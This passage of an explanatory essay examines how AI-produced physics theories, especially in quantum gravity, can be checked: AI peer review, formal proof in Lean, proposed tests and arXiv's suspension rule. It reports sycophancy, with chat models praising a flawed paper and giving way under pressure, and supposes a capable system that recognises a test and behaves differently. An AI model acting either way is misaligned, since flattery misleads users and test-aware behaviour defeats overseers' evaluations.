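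Combining models is more useful when they are looking for faults. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93. An objection is valuable even if only one model raises it, because someone can check it. A lack of objections is less informative. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The weak point of an untested theory is often an omission too, an assumption that its author never states.

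### Training for approval

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so the models learn to give answers that people like. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Oppenheim suggests testing this with a Nature paper by Aziz and Howl, which claims that gravity can create quantum entanglement even if gravity is classical. He says a model will probably call the paper groundbreaking, will fail to find the mistakes when told there are at least two, and will agree that the paper is fatally flawed once it sees his critique.

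The economist Alexis Akira Toda had a similar experience, described in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026). He asked several models about a 1985 proof by Jean Tirole that he knew was wrong. Every model first said that the result was correct or essentially correct, then changed its verdict as he pressed his objections. His objections were right, so his conversations can't show whether the models would also have given way to wrong objections. Both accounts are anecdotal, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

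Readers' approval matters more for a theory that nobody can test, because the theory only has to satisfy them. Some of those readers may be AI systems too. A commenter under *Theoretical Physics Slop* reported that a journal from a large publisher had already sent an AI-generated referee report. Authors can also keep asking an AI for new drafts or opinions until they get one they like.

### How communities settle on an answer

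A theory's popularity is informative if many people have judged it separately. In simulations published from 2007 onwards, the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed that communication can make popularity less informative. His simulated scientists choose between two methods, one slightly better than the other, and learn from their own results and their neighbours'. When everyone sees everyone else's results, the community settles faster but is more likely to settle on the worse method. A few unlucky early results can persuade everyone to give up the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would show it is better. Zollman concluded that communities benefit from a period in which people disagree.

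An AI model that everyone consults could have the same effect as too much communication. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated 100 scientists who each made 20 yes-or-no choices about how to do their research. The value of each choice depended on several others. An AI system could advise on ten of the choices, and it told everyone to copy the scientist who was currently doing best.

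This advice reduced the diversity of approaches by about 25 per cent on average. It improved the final results only if the ten choices were largely unrelated to the other ten and scientists did not ask for advice too often. Communities whose members had broad skills often gained at first but ended up worse off than they would have been without AI. Advice that took account of each scientist's other choices worked much better and sometimes increased diversity.

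Every scientist in this model can see how well an approach is working and rejects advice that would make it worse. That assumption is reasonable for drug discovery, the paper's running example. Theorists working on quantum gravity have no such measure and may use their colleagues' approval instead. The simulation therefore probably understates the risk for untestable theories, though it is only a simulation.

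Evidence from real papers is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, of which about 311,000 used AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. But their papers covered a 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics than the same number of papers without AI, and were followed by 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. AI users clustered in areas with plenty of data.

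This comparison shows that papers using AI are more alike than other papers, but not that science as a whole has narrowed, since less than 1 per cent of the papers used AI. Most of the AI methods they used also predate chatbots, and a pull towards topics with plentiful data should hardly affect quantum gravity, which has almost none. Bekkerman and colleagues looked at all papers, whether or not they used AI, and found that topics in physics and mathematics were as diverse after 2022 as before. Computer science had narrowed steadily since 2015, well before chatbots. Kusumegi and colleagues' citation data even suggest a slight broadening. So far there is no good evidence that language models have narrowed theoretical physics, but these studies mostly cover a time before AI could carry out a research project.

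### Cheap refutation

AI also makes it easier to find out that a theory is wrong. Nobel laureate Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles has more than 2,000 citations, but an error in it went uncorrected for about 40 years, until Toda and a colleague found it without AI. Toda then pointed ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to the faulty step and asked for a counterexample. With memory and web search switched off, the model eventually produced one that differed from the published counterexample, along with a complete proof. With another economics paper, the model found the error after a single request and gave a proof that Toda thought more elegant than his own. But the correction had been available since 2023, so the model may have seen it in training.

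Toda concludes that a competent economist with a leading model can outperform current peer review, but that the model doesn't find deep errors by itself. Physicists' experience with newer models is more encouraging. Karch now sends one of his old papers a day to GPT-6 Astra and gets comments on nearly every one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers and reports that the strongest systems found 57 to 73 per cent of the subtle ones, while the weakest found almost none.

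Checks like these could undo much of the damage in the polished-papers example. Suppose an AI reviewer caught 70 per cent of the unsound papers that the referee let through and rejected none of the sound ones. The chance that a surviving paper is sound would rise from 36 to 65 per cent. This estimate is optimistic, because Litvak did not count false alarms, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

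If AI makes it easier to refute claims, scientists could also defer less to famous authors. A young researcher who doubts a laureate's proof no longer needs a sympathetic colleague to help look for a counterexample, and a valid counterexample refutes the claim whoever presents it, even if AI referees favour famous authors in their overall ratings. But a counterexample can only refute a claim about what follows from the assumptions, and Rovelli and the string theorists disagree mostly about which assumptions to make.

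Sabine Hossenfelder sees another benefit. In a comment under *Theoretical Physics Slop*, she predicted that AI would soon flood journals with new varieties of dark matter and modified gravity. This would show how absurd it is to mass-produce such theories, and journals would finally refuse them. Woit replied that he saw no reason why reviewers would learn to tell worthless work from worthwhile work, and thought the flood was more likely to finish the field off. Hossenfelder is probably right that technical skill will earn less credit when anyone can buy it, but Woit doubts that reviewers will have a better way to judge papers.

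### Decisions that cannot wait for a test

A mistake about quantum gravity wastes money and careers, but nobody has to act on the theory. In other fields, people have to make decisions based on arguments that are hard to test. Economists use models like Tirole's to advise governments about financial bubbles, and a wrong theorem can shape that advice long before there is data from a crisis.

The problem is acute in AI safety, the study of how to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm. Researchers can test a safety method on existing models, and much of their work is as testable as any other engineering. But they often need to know whether the method will still work on a more capable system, perhaps one that can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Until that system exists, they have to extrapolate, and any error may lie in an assumption that nobody has written down.

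A company that wants to release a new model also benefits from a convincing case that the model is safe. It may use its current model to help write the case and similar models to review it, so they could all miss the same flaw. Baig and colleagues found that models are still poor judges of which safety proposals are promising. Physicists who trust the wrong theory of quantum gravity can keep looking for a better one, but a developer who relies on a mistaken safety argument may discover the mistake only when the system fails.

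## Checks for theories that experiment cannot reach

Even when no experiment can test a theory, physicists can check it for faulty derivations and for conflicts with physics that experiments have confirmed. Some have proposed more systematic ways to do this now that AI can write theories faster than people can read them.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal verification is the most reliable check on a derivation. An author writes the definitions, assumptions, claim and proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones, no matter who or what found the proof. According to *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, independent researchers and Lean users confirmed the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis after its announcement on 20 November. Other mathematicians therefore did not have to trust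 the model that helped find it.

The kernel can have bugs, but other programs can repeat the check. A more common problem is that the claim in the code differs from the claim in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The same claim about Lean's natural numbers is false, because they include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this statement as a claim but would reject any proof of it. A claim that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it may be easy to prove.

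In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. Comparing a claim with its code can also take a long time. Xena describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

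### What a checked proof leaves open in physics

Definitions in physics are also supposed to describe nature. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) defines a particle in Lean by its velocity and a positive mass. Lean can then prove that the particle's kinetic energy, ½mv², is never negative. But it cannot check whether the definition suits a given object, and the formula is wrong for an electron moving close to the speed of light. People still have to judge whether the code expresses the intended physics and whether that physics is true.

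Even a verified theorem can apply to nothing. Suppose an AI system proved in Lean that every theory satisfying certain axioms of quantum gravity gives black holes a finite entropy. If no theory satisfies those axioms, the theorem is true but useless, just as it is true that every even prime above 2 is divisible by 7, since there are none. Krippendorf and colleagues therefore treat proving what follows from the assumptions as a separate task from proving that some model satisfies them.

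Formalisation has already exposed a real mistake in particle physics. Some physicists extend the Standard Model with a second Higgs field, and a widely cited 2006 paper gave a condition for such models to be stable, meaning that their potential energy cannot fall without limit. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, found that the condition was not sufficient. The potential energy has the form

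V = K × J₂ + K² × J₄

Here K measures the overall strength of the two fields, and J₂ and J₄ depend only on their relative direction. When J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest energy in that direction is −J₂²/(4J₄), which is finite. But there may be no lower limit that holds for every direction. If J₂ = −x and J₄ = x⁴ at a small angle x, for example, the lowest energy is −1/(4x²), which falls without limit as x approaches zero. The 2006 condition failed in borderline cases, and the correct one requires a single lower limit for all directions.

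Tooby-Smith expects the mistake to have little effect on later work. But he chose the paper because he thought it was likely to be correct, and it was one of the first research papers in physics that anyone tried to formalise. He believes it is the first physics paper in which formalisation has revealed a serious error. One paper isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but this case suggests that expert readers can miss such mistakes for twenty years.

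Formalized physics is still far from quantum gravity. In *Formalization of QFT* (2026), Douglas, Hoback and colleagues used AI coding assistants to construct a quantum field theory in Lean and prove that it satisfies a standard list of axioms. They assumed three mathematical theorems, which they and others later proved or avoided. But the theory describes free particles, which do not interact, so it is the simplest case. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) covers a recent theorem about quantum information whose original proof contained a gap. Huxiu also mentions AI results that researchers checked with Lean or by recalculation. These concern black holes and Yang–Mills theories, the family that includes the theories of the strong and weak forces.

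Physlib, the main shared Lean library for physics, includes basic electromagnetism and parts of string theory, quantum field theory and quantum information. Its contributors start from whatever assumptions a calculation needs instead of trying to derive all of physics from one set of axioms, so their results hold only under those assumptions. Mathlib, the counterpart library for mathematics, had 289,120 theorems by September 2026 and, unlike Physlib, has paid reviewers.

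AI makes writing proofs much less work, but Krippendorf and colleagues find it weaker at choosing definitions, a choice that Lean can't check. They add that fast production can leave huge libraries that no human has reviewed. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, runs to 13 million lines. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues warn that rushing to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. Proving many known consequences of a definition is a partial check on it, since a wrong definition is unlikely to produce them all.

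Checking the proofs in Lean would have helped to different degrees with the two best-known AI-assisted physics papers. A Lean version of Chandrasekaran's argument would have had to prove the finiteness he needed or list it as an assumption. Lean would also have rejected a proof that every nonlinear theory fails Hsu's condition, because Weinberg's theory passes. But Lean could not have shown that the condition was the wrong test for faster-than-light signals unless someone had formalised those signals too.

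Formal proof could make string theory easier to refute. Krippendorf and colleagues suggest trying to prove that every solution of the theory, under clearly stated assumptions, has a particular effect at low energies. Examining many solutions cannot establish this, because the next one might be an exception. If such a proof existed and experimenters found that the effect was absent, physicists would have to give up either string theory or one of the assumptions.

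### Tests that a theory of quantum gravity should pass

Oppenheim thinks physics has nothing equivalent to Lean, so he wants physicists to agree on tests that any theory of quantum gravity should pass. Otherwise authors can choose whichever tests their own theory passes. He offers three quick ones.

One check is whether the theory obtains the entropy of a black hole by counting its internal states. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the Bekenstein–Hawking formula gives an entropy of about 10⁷⁷ in natural units, which should equal the logarithm of the number of states. This check rules out presenting an older kind of calculation, which identifies no states, as an explanation of the entropy. A theory can still be adjusted to pass, though. In loop quantum gravity, the count gives an entropy proportional to the black hole's area, as it should, but theorists have usually set a free parameter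 to make the entropy match the formula.

Oppenheim also asks whether the author has shown that the theory has the symmetry of general relativity, rather than assumed it as an axiom. The remaining test is whether the theory turns into general relativity in the classical limit, where quantum effects become negligible. A theory that fails this test contradicts the measured orbits of planets, so this is the closest of the three to an ordinary empirical test.

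Failing these tests is stronger evidence against a theory than passing them is for it, because incompatible theories already reproduce the black hole entropy. There is little evidence yet that the tests work. Oppenheim published them in the same post where he judged that Chandrasekaran's paper failed them, so he had not settled on them before seeing it. A fairer trial would have several physicists apply the tests to a mixture of sound and flawed proposals without knowing which were which. It would have to use simpler theories whose faults are known, because nobody has a correct theory of quantum gravity to include.

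Theories can also be written to pass published tests. If one wrong theory in ten passed each test by luck, and passing one test didn't make passing the others more likely, one wrong theory in a thousand would pass all three. That is a strong filter for the few theories a physicist can write in a career, but if AI systems produced 10,000 wrong theories, about ten would pass.

Oppenheim also wants researchers in each programme to list its known obstacles in public. A critic or an AI agent could then check whether a new paper overcomes them, and authors could not easily leave out the awkward obstacles. Post Quantum's *Postquantum gravity*, the first part of Oppenheim's status report on his own theory, promises a "frank assessment of the weaknesses". But people are poor at seeing the faults in their own programme. Rivals could contribute to each list, though Ritson's study suggests they would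 disagree about which obstacles are serious.

*How to train your slop cannon*, a guide by Oppenheim, Tobias Osborne and Danielle Loader for physicists who use AI, collects some of the methods they have developed in practice for separating sound results from "slop", or worthless AI output. In Post Quantum's *Large Language Models*, Oppenheim agrees with Osborne that coding agents resemble "hyperactive Masters students", fast and tireless but very unreliable. Extra checking tools can make the agents more reliable, but users need to know the physics well to see where the agents go wrong. This is the experience of two enthusiasts, not a controlled comparison, and their advice is most useful to authors who want to find their own mistakes.

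### arXiv's one-year suspension

Submission rules can also penalize careless authors. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for anyone whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model had written. Examples listed by 404 Media include citations of works that do not exist and leftover messages from the model, such as an offer to make changes or a reminder to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich reasoned that after such a mistake "we can't trust anything in the paper".

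CERN Courier (2026) describes how arXiv applies the rule. Software flags suspicious papers, and readers can report those it misses. Co-authors usually share responsibility, but when a paper has thousands of authors, arXiv leaves the main penalty to the team. After the year is up, some authors must first have their work accepted by a reputable journal or conference, a requirement that typically covers three papers.

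The demand for incontrovertible evidence protects innocent authors. If software wrongly flagged even 1 per cent of the 42,000 papers that arXiv received in October, about 420 papers would lead to undeserved bans. Even so, a commentator in Physics World points out that a careful author who copies a bad reference from someone else's paper could get all the co-authors banned.

A high threshold also lets most bad work through. An author can delete the leftover messages and check every reference in an afternoon without checking any equations. The papers by Hsu and Chandrasekaran had none of the listed faults. Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of arXiv, told Nature that moderators can no longer judge a paper by how well it deals with earlier work and methods. He said that reading the abstract or even skimming the whole text often fails to reveal AI slop, and he called this an "existential threat" to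 the system, according to *Flooded Zones Part 1* (DSHR's Blog, 2026).

The rule catches carelessness, but a paper with invented references is only probably bad, and a paper without them may be just as bad. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that detection tools soon go out of date as AI improves and users adapt.

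Sending suspended authors to journals and conferences assumes that referees there read the papers. The detection company Pangram estimated that AI had written 21 per cent of the reviews for a leading machine learning conference. The proportion may be lower in physics, but passing peer review means less if AI wrote the review as well as the paper.

DSHR's Blog proposes that journals automatically reject any paper with too high an AI score. This is a bad rule for theoretical physics, because it would reject correct derivations along with nonsense, and authors could avoid it by rewriting the prose.

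### Disclosure, anonymity and opponents

Disclosure can show readers where to look for errors, though it does not catch them. Krippendorf and colleagues name the three AI models they used, say they used them only for wording, grammar and figure scripts, and state that one author works for a company that sells AI tools for formalisation. Chandrasekaran's vaguer acknowledgement is less useful. Authors should also report how many versions of a theory they discarded before one matched a known result.

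Disclosure relies on honesty, and authors who expect referees to mark down AI-assisted work have a reason not to disclose it. Some formalisers suggest that contributors should understand their result well enough to give an expert-level talk about it, however the work was done. Physicists could apply this standard at seminars, where an author who had only supervised a model would struggle with questions about a key step. This would take time and favour confident speakers.

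Experiments have found that famous names give papers an advantage in review, and anonymous review would remove some of it. But anonymity conflicts with disclosure, because a statement about a company tie can identify the author. A journal could let referees submit a first verdict on the anonymous paper and only then show them the author's name and interests. This would not help much in theoretical physics while authors post their papers on arXiv first.

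In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and state beforehand what each result would mean. One such collaboration tested integrated information theory before the 2023 letter that called the theory "pseudoscience", but agreeing on the test did not end the dispute.

Oppenheim has bet Penington and Rovelli, at odds of 5,000 to 1, that gravity is not quantum. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Who Bets That Gravity Can't Be Quantized* (2023), he would collect his winnings in items such as crisps that cost no more than 20 pence each. The odds reflect how improbable the others consider his view, but only an experiment can settle the bet.

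When no foreseeable experiment can test a theory, opponents would have to agree on a calculation instead. Chandrasekaran and Mogni, for instance, could decide which results for the scattering of two gravitons would count against Chandrasekaran's theory before either of them or an AI system does the calculation. The calculation could expose an inconsistency, and agreeing in advance would prevent both sides from reinterpreting the result. But passing would show only that the theory is consistent and would not confirm it, and rivals have little incentive to work for months on someone else's theory.

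### What strict filters could lose

Strict filters may shut out people with sound ideas but no connections. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, arXiv now requires first-time contributors to obtain an endorsement from an established author. That is easy for a doctoral student at a large university and hard for someone working alone. Suppose outsiders submit 1,000 theories, two of them sound, and a filter rejects 99 per cent of the unsound ones and half of the sound ones. Readers would then face about 11 papers, one of them sound, instead of 1,000 with two sound ones. Most readers would accept that trade-off, but a good idea would be lost without anyone knowing.

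Oppenheim's career shows that an unpopular idea can survive when its author has a university post. He joked to FirstPrinciples (2024) that 99 per cent of his colleagues at first thought he was a crackpot, and that the figure had since fallen to 70 per cent. An amateur with the same theory would probably have been ignored. Formal verification is fairer to amateurs, because Lean checks their proofs exactly as it checks a laureate's, but it cannot help an outsider whose contribution is a new physical assumption.

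Fixed criteria can also favour existing programmes, because the people who choose the criteria learned what matters from those programmes. A test of whether a theory avoids a fixed background space would suit loop quantum gravity, and a test of whether it unifies all the forces would suit string theory. Oppenheim's tests do not obviously favour his own theory, because it treats gravity as classical and it is unclear what counting a black hole's quantum states would then mean.

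New theories also need time. Oppenheim writes that showing how general relativity emerges has long been the main open problem for loop quantum gravity, the best-developed programme of its type, so a strict rule would have excluded the programme decades ago. String theory failed as an account of the strong force before anyone took it seriously as a theory of gravity. His tests are therefore better for judging claims to have solved quantum gravity than for deciding which ideas physicists may publish or pursue.
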